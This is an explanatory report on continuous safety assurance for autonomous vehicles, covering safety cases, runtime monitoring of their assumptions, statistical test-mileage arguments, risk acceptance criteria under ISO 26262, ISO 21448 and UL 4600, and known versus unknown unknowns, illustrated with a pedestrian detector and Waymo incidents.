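# Runtime monitoring of assurance uncertainty and continuous safety assurance for autonomous systems

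## Safety cases and why they can stop being valid in operation

Continuous safety assurance is the practice of keeping the argument for a system's safety justified for as long as the system operates. It matters most for autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, drones and inspection robots, which sense their surroundings and act without a person deciding each action. Before release, the makers of such a system argue from evidence that its risk is acceptable. After release, they use data from operation to check whether the argument still holds, and they change the argument or the system if it does not. Much of that data comes from runtime monitoring, which consists of checks that run while the system operates.

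An autonomous system's operational design domain (ODD) is the range of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which its designers intend it to operate. The domain can differ from place to place. Until November 2026, the American robotaxi company Waymo allowed its cars on freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

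Within its domain, the machine relies on a perception component to turn raw data from cameras and other sensors into a list of surrounding objects and their positions. In many vehicles this component is a machine-learning model. Developers train the model on many labelled images, adjusting its internal parameters until its outputs match the labels, rather than writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers therefore have no specification from which to predict how the model will treat a new image. They have its results on the images they tried, and those results are good evidence only about similar images.

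### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, with its evidence and assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Road-vehicle standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases* that new systems in British defence, nuclear power and rail have long needed a safety case before approval. Driverless vehicles now face a similar demand. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for them. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety-case approach.

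A safety case consists mainly of claims, evidence and assumptions. A claim is a statement that the safety case is meant to establish, such as "the brakes stop the car within 40 metres". Evidence is material offered to support a claim, such as a test report. An assumption is a statement taken as true without support.

Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines the symbols:

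- A rectangle holds a goal, which is the notation's word for a claim.
- A parallelogram holds a strategy, a short description of how the lower claims add up to the higher one.
- A circle holds a solution, which is a reference to an item of evidence.
- An oval with the letter A holds an assumption, and one with the letter J holds a justification for a choice the authors made.
- A separate context symbol gives the scope within which a claim applies, such as a definition of the operating environment.

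In GSN, an arrow with a solid head runs from a claim to whatever supports it. An arrow with a hollow head links a claim or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. Loops are not allowed, so a claim cannot support itself, even indirectly. An assumption attached to a claim applies to the entire argument beneath that claim, so one false assumption high in the diagram can undermine much of the argument. According to the standard, drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The diagram shows what its authors assert, so a critic or a monitor can check those specific assertions.

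### A pedestrian detector

In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) give a small example of a self-driving road vehicle with an object-detection component that contains a machine-learning model. One of the component's safety requirements is called SR1. They don't specify its wording, but they judge the detector by the number of pedestrians it misses per 1,000 miles, so SR1 can be read as an upper limit on that rate.

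The claim at the top of the example is that the detector satisfies SR1. Part of its support comes from the way engineers developed the detector: the model meets the requirements allocated to it, the design decisions were appropriate, the development process was rigorous, and a design review found no hazardous errors. The rest comes from testing, and has three parts:

- The detector passed the relevant test cases, as the test results show.
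- The test cases are sufficient to demonstrate SR1 within the vehicle's defined operating context.
- The test platform, meaning the hardware on which the tests ran, is sufficiently representative of the actual vehicle.

The test results show only that one version of the detector, on one set of hardware, passed one set of cases. Applying them to a car in traffic next winter depends on the claims about the operating context and the test platform. If either claim is false, the conclusion may be wrong even if every test report is accurate.

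### Three ways to fail after release

Habli's slides, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, list what a safety argument typically depends on, including the system's design, its configuration and environment, the known hazards and the claim that there are no others, the estimated risk of each hazard, and the effectiveness of the measures against it. Habli adds that all of these can and often do change.

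A safety case can stop being valid when the operating environment changes. Suppose engineers tested the detector on streets where people walk or cycle, and a year later electric scooters are common there, or the operator opens the service in a city with darker roads. The claim that the test cases cover the operating context was true at release but is now false, even though the vehicle is the same.

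**The system changes.** A supplier replaces a camera, a mechanic fits a different processor, or the developer releases new detection software. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy treat a change to the vehicle as a challenge to the claim about the test platform, and a change to the software as a challenge to the claims about its development. A change rarely affects only one claim. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes the safety case as a web of interdependent parts in which a single change can set off a "ripple effect". A new camera undermines the claim about the test platform and the test results that depend on it. It may also undermine the claim about the machine-learning model, which was trained on the old camera's images, and any claim about another component that uses the camera.

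People also change the system. Habli's slides show pages from a Boeing 757 handbook beside the same pages annotated by pilots, to illustrate how the system in use comes to differ from the documented one. Habli also quotes a warning about "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety" from the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft.

**An assumption was false from the start.** Operation can expose such an error even if neither the world nor the vehicle has changed. Waymo's recall of almost 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 is probably an example. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), the driving software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, and cars in San Francisco and Phoenix had driven into closed areas. Freeway roadworks are not new, and US officials found the fault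 in every recalled vehicle, so any argument that relied on the software to recognise a closed lane was likely wrong before the first car entered one.

Later events showed that a repaired safety argument can also contain a false assumption. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited recurring incursions despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Nobody was hurt. Waymo then restricted its freeway service in other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance.

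It can be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. If a fleet starts to miss more pedestrians than the tests predicted, the streets may have changed, a software update may have made the detector worse, or the tests may have overestimated the detector's performance from the start. All three can produce the same number of misses, but each needs a different repair.

### Why longer testing is not enough

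One response is to test for longer before release, but showing that dangerous failures are rare takes many miles of driving. Suppose these failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is then e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below a limit λ₀, testers need e^(−λ₀n) to be at most 0.05, which means driving about 3/λ₀ miles without a failure. For a limit of one failure per 100 million miles, that is about 300 million miles.

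Even completing all these test miles would prove less than it seems to. The calculation assumes that the same vehicle drives the test miles and the future miles under the same conditions. These assumptions are the claims about operating context and test platform, and extra miles on the same roads don't support them. If the software is updated halfway through, the earlier miles may no longer count. Long and varied testing is still worth doing because it catches many assumptions that were false from the start, but it catches those that are rarely violated last. Paoletto notes that Waymo expands in steps that include closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads.

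Mathematical proof has a similar gap. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) explains that testing explores only a finite subset of a system's behaviours, whereas model checking examines every behaviour that a formal model allows. The paper applies model checking to a robot that inspects a nuclear storage facility. But the proof applies only to the modelled robot, and we still have to assume that the real robot and building match the model.

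Weiss and Trapp (2019) argue in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* that a system should assess the risk of its actual situation while it runs, and that strict worst-case assumptions would make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost. Under such assumptions, a car would always have to drive as if the street were dark, wet and full of children. Runtime analysis also has far fewer possible states to cover, because many variables that are open during development have definite values at runtime, as Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*. For example, engineers must consider every combination of weather, traffic and component faults at design time, while the car faces only one of them at any moment at runtime.

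### From dynamic safety cases to continuous assurance

Safety engineers have long called the safety case a living document, but practice often differed. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) summarise the traditional view that the argument serves to get a system approved and should not need frequent updates. On this view, if operation forces an update, the argument was invalid to begin with. Standards did require revision after a change, but *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* found that they gave little advice on how to do it.

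In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed connecting the safety argument to operational data, using an example from aviation. According to Habli's slides, the aim is to continuously compute confidence in the safety of ongoing operations and update the reasoning about it before harm occurs. In a repeating four-step cycle, engineers identify the sources of uncertainty in the safety case and link them to measurable variables, monitor those variables, analyse how the data affect confidence in each claim, and respond.

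Software links the data to the argument by applying update rules written in advance. In one of Habli's examples, the argument assumes that traffic density is below some number *n*. If the measured density reaches *n*, a rule removes the branches of the argument that depended on that assumption. Another rule creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence behind a claim when confidence in it falls below a threshold. The 2015 paper was a short sketch, and the slides leave open how to choose which uncertainties matter most, how to combine confidence across connected claims, and whether rewriting an argument by rule needs a new theory.

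Researchers reached a similar idea for self-adaptive systems, which are programs that reconfigure themselves as conditions change. Because these systems change during normal operation, no approval before release can cover every version. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) defines perpetual assurances as an enduring process in which people and the system together keep providing new evidence that the system meets its requirements, from inception through operation. Ordinary work before release can provide evidence about the parts of the system that uncertainty barely affects. The remaining evidence must come at runtime, once observation has reduced the uncertainty enough.

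Weyns and colleagues set ten requirements for such a process, some of them demanding. The updated argument must be ready before the system enters operations that the old argument did not cover. The monitoring must not disturb the system's normal work, and human experts must be able to audit the results. The tools used for assurance must also be assured, so if a model checker produces evidence at runtime, someone has to certify it for that use.

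Frameworks from the 2020s combine these lines of work. Schleiss and colleagues use runtime monitors to detect departures from design-time assumptions, and Abeywickrama and colleagues link design, operation and later modification in one process. Terminology still varies. Abeywickrama and colleagues use "dynamic assurance" to mean confidence that the system still meets its safety requirements during operation, and "continuous assurance" to mean assurance across the whole life cycle. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses "dynamic assurance" for an approach that ties safety performance measurements to the contents of the safety case.

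The UN rules of June 2026 also require manufacturers to monitor and report on performance continuously after deployment, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The maintenance of safety cases has advanced less. Abeywickrama and colleagues, citing earlier work by Cârlan and others, describe it as largely manual, costly and error-prone.

These methods have different names but follow the same loop of observing, comparing the observations with the safety argument, reacting and revising. For the pedestrian detector, the operator observes how often the fleet misses pedestrians, what light and weather the cars drive in, and which hardware and software they run. Engineers or software compare these observations with the claims that support SR1, but they can miss a failure that nobody arranged to observe. When an observation contradicts a claim, the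 operator first limits the danger, perhaps by lowering the cars' speed, keeping them off certain roads or grounding the fleet. Engineers then look for the cause, repair the detector or narrow its domain, and revise the safety case to match. The cars return to the road under the revised argument, and engineers or software check that argument against new observations.

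## Safety as the absence of unreasonable risk

Engineers can only compare field data with a safety argument if the claim at the top of the argument has a definite meaning. For road vehicles, that claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. The phrase comes from ISO 26262, an international standard on the safety of vehicle electronics, which builds it up from simpler terms. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the main steps from the 2018 edition:

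- Harm is physical injury or damage to persons.
- A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour.
- Risk is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm.
- Unreasonable risk is risk judged unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts".
- Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have put their safety measures in place. A safety case has to show that this risk is not unreasonable. Engineers can estimate how often a car will injure someone and how badly, but whether people should accept that amount of injury is a social judgement.

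Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, by how often the vehicle is in situations where the hazard could cause harm, and by how well the people involved could still avoid that harm. Koopman and Widen point out that this last rating is problematic for a car with no driver, and that the standard does not explicitly require adding up the risks of separate hazards. Small risks can add up to a large one. A thousand hazards that each cause one death per 10 billion km together cause one death per 10 million km, about 12 times the rate on American roads. Under UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, engineers instead assess the risk of the whole system. UL 4600 strongly recommends summing the risks of separate hazards, and it also counts damage to property and the environment as a loss.

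### Harm from a system that works as built

A malfunction in ISO 26262 is a departure from what the designers intended, such as a short circuit or a programming error. An autonomous car can also hurt someone when every part works as designed, because the design is not good enough for the situation. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

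The standard calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency. It may lie in the specification, if the designers left out or misdescribed something the car needed to do, or in performance, if the technology is not capable enough. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour. In an example from Koopman and Widen, a detector may not recognise a construction worker dressed in yellow if few people in the training images wear yellow. This example fits the performance kind, and the worker's clothing is the triggering condition.

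One of the accidents they describe looks more like a gap in the specification, because pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, but not when a person is under the car. Another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but still hit the person. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the person underneath.

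Some triggering conditions are not known before release. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) describes the standard's method as a repeated search for triggering conditions. Engineers change the design or restrict where the car may drive to address the conditions they find, then argue that those they have not found are acceptably unlikely. According to the paper, the standard gives no guidance on how to set a numerical limit for the conditions not found. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that the standard has general guidelines for finding performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for insufficiencies of specification.

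The search works poorly if the danger is spread over very many rare conditions, which Koopman and Widen call a heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose there are 10,000 triggering conditions and a car meets each of them once per 100 million km on average. Together they occur about once every 10,000 km. A test of 10 million km would reveal only about 950 of them. Even after engineers had fixed the car's response to all 950, it would still meet one of the remaining conditions about every 11,000 km.

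### How "unreasonable" becomes a criterion

To apply the definition, a developer needs what ISO 21448 calls an acceptance criterion and a validation target. The criterion represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, and the target is a value used to argue that the car meets the criterion. For example, the criterion could be "fewer collisions than human drivers", and the target could be a certain distance driven without a collision. Safety engineers have several established ways to set a criterion.

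| Criterion | What a new system has to achieve | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Any further reduction in risk would cost grossly more than it is worth | British safety regulation |
| At least as good overall (GAMAB, from the French) | Total risk no higher than that of the system it replaces | French railways |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Only a small addition to the lowest natural death rate of any age group | German railways |
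| Positive risk balance | Less harm than human drivers cause | Driverless cars |
| Target level of safety | An estimated accident rate below a fixed figure | Aviation |

These criteria can give different answers for the same vehicle. The rule of minimum endogenous mortality starts from the natural death rate of older children and young adolescents, about 2 per 10,000 a year, and allows one technical system to add a twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. American road crashes killed about 39,000 people in 2024, roughly 12 per 100,000 residents. A driverless fleet that replaced every human driver and halved the deaths would have a positive risk balance but exceed the mortality limit about sixfold. ALARP has no fixed limit. It requires a manufacturer to fit a cheap extra sensor that could prevent deaths, even if its cars are already safer than human drivers.

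Aviation sets very low numerical targets for risk. A common target for mid-air collisions en route is 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours for each dimension in which aircraft are kept apart. Burton and McDermid mention a comparable European figure for automated driving of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, which at an average speed of 50 km/h is one event per 500 million km.

Regulators mostly compare driverless cars with human drivers. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that both UN Regulation 157 and the EU's 2022 rules use the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline. The idea of a positive risk balance goes back to a German ethics commission, which concluded in 2017 that licensing automated systems is justifiable only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving.

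Choosing a human baseline is hard because fatality rates depend on the road, the car, the weather and the driver. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that the most dangerous type of road in Pennsylvania has about five times the fatality rate per mile of the safest. A new robotaxi on dry city streets should not get credit for beating an average that includes 12-year-old cars, snow and drunk drivers. Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy". If a manufacturer adds automatic emergency braking and a computer driver at the same time, the car may beat the national average because of the brakes alone, even if the computer drives worse than a person would in the same car.

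### How Waymo uses the definition

Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) makes the absence of unreasonable risk the top-level goal of the company's safety case. Under that goal, it divides hazards into three classes. Architectural hazards come from the design of the platform, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from the way the car drives, such as passing too close to other road users. In-service operational hazards come from other aspects of operating the car, such as badly secured cargo or an intruder inside it.

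Each class needs its own acceptance criteria. Some criteria apply to aggregate measures, such as collisions per million miles, and others to single events. Favarò and colleagues want both because a vehicle can have a good overall record and still behave badly in a particular situation. In November 2026, for example, Waymo's cars entered freeway closures. Nobody was hurt, so the incidents would not have changed an injury rate, but California still judged them an imminent hazard.

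*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it approves a new release. For one, Waymo compares the car's predicted collision rate, broken down by severity, with a human benchmark. For another, it tests the car in conflicts started by other road users and compares the result with a reference model, a simulated driver who is unimpaired and watching the road. Other criteria cover traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that stop or get stranded where they block others. Several criteria concern the company's own work, such as whether engineers have finished the required safety analyses.

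People combine the twelve results by judgement, since Favarò and colleagues do not think such different risks can currently be fully summed as numbers. The owner of each method writes a report, a committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also decides the conditions and cities for the release, how quickly it spreads across the fleet, and its maximum total mileage. The mileage cap limits how many people a flawed release can hurt, but it does not make any single trip safer.

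The paper contains no target values. Favarò and colleagues say industry and regulators first need to agree on which measures to use, and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to determine readiness. An outsider can therefore examine the structure of Waymo's decision but not the level of risk the company accepts. This is a weakness under a definition that rests on society's judgement, because the company's own board currently approves the numbers.

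### The distance needed without a collision

Suppose a developer wants to show that its cars collide less often than human drivers do. British police recorded about 137,000 collisions over 327 billion vehicle miles in 2016, which is roughly one per 3.85 million km. As with any failure that happens independently and at a constant rate, 95% confidence takes about three times the mean distance between collisions, driven without one. If *m* is that mean distance, the required distance *d* is:

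d = −ln(0.05) × m ≈ 3.0 × 3.85 million km ≈ 11.5 million km

The 95% means that a car no better than the human average would get through 11.5 million km without a collision at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the car is safe. One collision during the test raises the required distance to about 18.3 million km, and two raise it to 24.2 million km.

Failing the test is also weak evidence that a car is dangerous, because many good cars fail it. A car that is twice as safe as the human average has only a 22% chance of completing 11.5 million km without a collision, and one that is ten times as safe still fails about a quarter of the time.

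Deaths are much rarer than collisions, so the test distances are much longer. *Certified Control* (2021) gives 275 million miles for 95% confidence that a driverless car has a lower fatality rate than a human-driven one. The distance varies with the country used as the baseline. With Koopman and Widen's figures of one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in Britain, the same formula gives about 222 million and 575 million miles. Showing a particular improvement over human drivers would take billions of miles, according to models from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo that Young (2020) reports in *Automated Driving System Safety*.

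CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles Before We Can Trust* (2025) reports that Waymo has driven 96 million miles with passengers. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, an equally deadly fleet would have a 38% chance of causing no deaths over that distance.

Software updates make the problem worse, because each one may restart the count. A company with 1,000 cars that each drive 300 km a day needs about 38 days to cover 11.5 million km. If it releases new software every four weeks, it never completes the test on any version. The same fleet would need about four years to drive the 275 million miles for fatalities.

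*Certified Control* holds that any change to the code invalidates the earlier statistics. That is probably too strict for a small change, such as one to how the car parks. Waymo combines tests of the new release with field data from older releases that it considers still relevant. This is reasonable, but it replaces a statistical result with the claim that the update did not make the car worse in any way that matters. Data from older releases cannot show, for example, that an update made the detector worse at dusk.

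Shared software also undermines the assumption that collisions are independent. Koopman and Widen note that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company could reverse it, and that a power cut or an overloaded phone network could disable hundreds of cars at once. A long period without incidents provides little evidence about the risk of such events.

### Objections to a risk threshold

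Koopman and Widen mainly object that a low total can conceal a shift of risk onto one group. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses. Few people would call that risk reasonable. Developers could set a separate limit for each group, as Waymo's criterion for pedestrians and cyclists partly does, but smaller groups provide less data. If pedestrians are a fifth of the people killed, it takes five times as many miles without a pedestrian death to reach the same confidence about pedestrians as about everyone together. For a group as small as children at school buses, no fleet is likely to gather enough data in time, so the developer has to rely on tests of the specific behaviour.

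Koopman and Widen also argue that a good average does not excuse negligence. In another of their examples, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. An otherwise excellent record would not excuse a human driver in court for running a stop sign. The example has some basis in fact, since US regulators had a driving system recalled for being programmed to roll through stops at up to 5.6 mph. Koopman and Widen therefore want to redefine acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, with a limit on total risk as only one of them.

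One serious objection is that strict safety requirements can lead to more deaths. Strigini cites an estimate by Kalra and Groves that soon introducing autonomous cars that prevent 10% of deaths would save more lives over 30 years than waiting for cars that prevent 90%. Koopman and Widen accept that constraints might reduce the net benefit, but they doubt that the public will tolerate avoidable deaths in exchange for a larger one.

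The other reply is that the existing definition is broad enough, because "valid societal moral concepts" can include fairness and obedience to traffic law. Favarò and colleagues call the choice between totals and individual events a false one, and Waymo checks both. The two sides still disagree about trade-offs. Waymo's reviewers weigh the twelve criteria together and give none formal priority, whereas Koopman and Widen would require a car to meet every constraint. Koopman and Widen also expect companies that care mainly about compliance to interpret a broad definition in whichever way costs them least.

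A threshold alone also leaves out how confident anyone can be that the car meets it. Suppose one fleet has had 1 collision in 10 million km and another has had 10 in 100 million km. Both average 10 million km per collision, which is better than the human figure of 3.85 million. At 95% confidence, the lower bound on that average is 2.1 million km for the smaller fleet and 5.9 million km for the larger one, so only the larger fleet's data are enough to conclude that it does better than human drivers.

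A developer can state a confidence level beside each safety target. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) does so for a target of fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. Suppose engineers are 97.5% confident that a car meets fewer than one stationary object per 100 km, and 97.5% confident that it hits fewer than one in 1,000 of them. Multiplying the two rates gives the target, and the chances of error add up to at most 5%, so the overall confidence is at least 95%.

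That 95% accounts only for sampling error. It would be the same if the engineers had counted objects on suburban roads and the fleet then drove in a city centre. Burton and McDermid use the term assurance uncertainty for this wider doubt about whether the argument is complete and valid. *What's Really Different with AI* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a form of residual risk, which developers can reduce but never eliminate in an open environment. On that view, an operator who claims an absence of unreasonable risk has to monitor the assumptions behind the risk estimate as well as collisions. The assumptions are also quicker to check. A count of stationary objects per kilometre could reveal the mismatch between suburb and city within days, while a rise in collisions might take months to distinguish from chance.

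## Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and assurance uncertainty

An operator can check an assumption only if someone has written it down, and people make some dangerous assumptions without knowing it. Safety engineers therefore distinguish chance variation from lack of knowledge, identified uncertainties from unidentified ones, and doubt about the vehicle and its surroundings from doubt about the safety argument. Papers often blur these distinctions.

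### Chance and lack of knowledge

Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in a process, and epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the process. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives a pedestrian's unpredictable appearance in the lane as an example of aleatory uncertainty.

Suppose a detector misses 10 of 1,000 pedestrians in a test. The 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the width of this interval reflects epistemic uncertainty. If it misses 1,000 of 100,000, the interval shrinks to between 0.94% and 1.06%. The extra data remove most of the epistemic uncertainty, but the detector still has about a 1% chance of missing the next pedestrian.

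Whether an outcome counts as chance depends on the model engineers use. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) shows this with an imaginary universe of two planets. Newton's laws predict exactly where each planet will be, whereas a model built from repeated sightings gives only the probability of finding a planet in a given region. Similarly, a detector that misses 1% of pedestrians overall could miss 0.2% by day and 5% at dusk, if one pedestrian in six appears at dusk. An engineer who records the light level can then explain part of what looked like chance.

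### Identified and unidentified uncertainty

A known unknown is an uncertainty that engineers identified at design time, although they do not know its value or whether it will occur in operation. An unknown unknown is a condition or weakness that they did not identify, which Gansch and Adee call ontological uncertainty. In Gansch and Adee's example of a two-planet universe, astronomers treat irregularly shaped planets as points and know that this makes their predictions slightly wrong, which is a known unknown. A third planet that disturbs the orbits is an unknown unknown, and the astronomers' models fail because they do not include it.

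Gansch and Adee use "known unknown" as another name for epistemic uncertainty. This usage is a little narrow, since designers can also foresee a chance event such as a child running into the road. Some writers use "known unknown" for aleatory uncertainty and "unknown unknown" for epistemic uncertainty, so readers have to check each author's usage.

The boundary between known and unknown unknowns is blurred. To tell them apart, Gansch and Adee ask, as a rule of thumb, whether a model is inaccurate or simply wrong, and how much a new observation surprises its builders. They measure surprise mathematically by conditional entropy, the average information about the real system that is still missing once the model is known. The surprise of a single event is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives it, so an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores about 10 bits. An event that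 the designers never listed has no probability in the model, so the formula gives no score for it.

### Doubt about the argument

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) describe assurance uncertainty as doubt about whether a safety argument is complete and valid. This doubt may concern the evidence, the reasoning, the choice of top-level claim, or whether the argument will remain valid over time. Burton and McDermid distinguish assurance uncertainty from specification uncertainty, which is about what safe behaviour would be, and technical uncertainty, which is about how the components will perform.

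Engineers can mark a doubtful step in a safety argument with an assurance claim point (ACP) and attach a separate argument for trusting that step. Burton's slides, *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023), describe this as separating properties of the product from properties of the argument.

Burton and Herd trace assurance uncertainty to the complexity of the environment, the task and the system. A city street contains more kinds of people, objects and behaviour than anyone can list. An autonomous car observes the street through noisy sensors with limited resolution and field of view, then interprets the data with imperfect models. Engineers therefore write incomplete requirements, called insufficiencies of specification. The trained model also has performance insufficiencies. It may fail on unfamiliar images, change its answer after a tiny change in the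 image, or give a wrong answer a high confidence score. Both kinds of insufficiency weaken the argument that the car is safe.

Burton and Herd also express the problem formally. Let *i* be an input, such as a camera image, and *M(i)* the model's output. *A* stands for the assumptions about the input and *G* for the guarantee that the output must meet, such as locating a hazardous object to within 20 cm. Ideally, *G* would hold for every input that satisfies *A*. No realistic model achieves this, so engineers accept one for which

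Pr( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) ≥ AC

where inputs occur as often as they do in the operational design domain and *AC* is the acceptance criterion, written here as a minimum probability of success. Engineers can't calculate the left-hand side, because they do not know exactly how often each input occurs and often cannot observe *G* directly. Instead they choose test samples, check a measurable property that they believe is related to *G*, and calculate an estimated failure rate:

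λ_M = (samples on which the property fails) ÷ (all samples)

Assurance uncertainty then includes not knowing how far λ_M is from the failure rate in operation.

The gap can come from the choice of samples. For example, the detector that misses 0.2% of pedestrians by day and 5% at dusk has a miss rate of 0.44% in a test where only one pedestrian in twenty appears at dusk. On streets where one pedestrian in six appears at dusk, its real miss rate is 1%. With 100,000 test pedestrians, the confidence interval extends only about 0.04 percentage points either side of 0.44%, so the result looks precise even though it is less than half the real rate.

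Assurance uncertainty can also arise when the property measured differs from the one guaranteed. Suppose the guarantee is that the car detects every pedestrian in time to brake, but engineers measure the share of single images in which it misses someone. A 1% share may mean that the detector loses each person for an occasional frame, which is probably harmless, or that it never sees one person in a hundred.

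To grade such doubts, Burton and Herd borrow a hierarchy from the economist Sheila Dow.

| Level | What is uncertain | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome of a chance process | Whether it misses the next pedestrian |
| 2 | A statistical estimate | Whether its miss rate is close to 1% |
| 3 | The completeness of the evidence | Whether the test images include enough dusk |
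| 4 | The structure of the situation | Whether engineers know everything that a pedestrian can look like |

Uncertainty at each level is mild if engineers know enough to judge precisely, severe if they can judge only partially, and at its worst if they know too little to judge at all. Burton and Herd would have high confidence in an argument only if its uncertainty is mild at all four levels. More test miles of the same kind mainly reduce uncertainty at level 2, while unknown unknowns belong to level 4.

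### The four scenario areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, divides driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), engineers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Discovering a scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and successfully fixing the system's response to it moves it to area 1. A team that finds many new dangers therefore enlarges area 2 even though it has made progress. Updating the software or deploying the system in a new city can add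 scenarios to area 3. ISO (2022) accordingly notes that an insufficiency is known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle".

Nobody can count the scenarios in area 3. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) finds that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but no way to determine how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are. A count would also be a poor measure of danger, because removing one scenario that a fleet meets every 1,000 km may reduce risk more than removing a hundred scenarios that it meets once every billion km each.

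The line between hazardous and non-hazardous behaviour is also unclear. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although several of its other definitions depend on that term. They propose defining it as "behaviour of the functionality which can lead to a hazard", where a hazard is any potential source of harm.

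In one example, a car follows a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The car's sensors can barely observe the truck's load, so the car does not increase its distance. Under the proposed definition, this omission is hazardous behaviour even if the ice stays on the roof. An operator who searches driving logs only for collisions and hard braking would classify the trip as uneventful.

### Four cases from the pedestrian detector

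Suppose a pedestrian detector's operational design domain includes fog, but the test set contains only 60 pedestrians in fog. The detector found them all. Engineers can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 5% of pedestrians in fog. The miss rate is a known unknown to the designers, who can reduce their uncertainty by testing more. An operator may not know of the problem if the safety case lists fog as part of the domain without giving the number of tests. The car's software may not detect the fog unless it estimates visibility.

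This case does not fit the four areas well, because placing a scenario in any of them requires deciding whether it is hazardous. ISO's term "potential triggering condition" fits better, because it means a condition that has not yet been shown to be able to start a dangerous reaction.

Suppose people start riding electric unicycles, which carry a standing rider at 25 km/h, and the designers never listed them. The detector may report a pedestrian with high confidence, and the planning software may then predict that the rider will move at walking speed. The unicycle is an unknown unknown to the designers, and the software has no category for it, even though the operator's roadside staff may see one every day. "Unknown" here means missing from the developers' models, which is where Gansch and Adee locate uncertainty.

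If a staff member reports the unicycles, they become a known unknown to the designers, who still have to measure how the car reacts to them. This doesn't affect the car's software until it is updated, which is why Burton and McDermid hold that resolving this kind of ignorance takes measures outside the system. Burton and Herd suggest relying less on lists by requiring the detector to find every obstacle, human or not. That would help the car detect the unicycle but not predict its speed.

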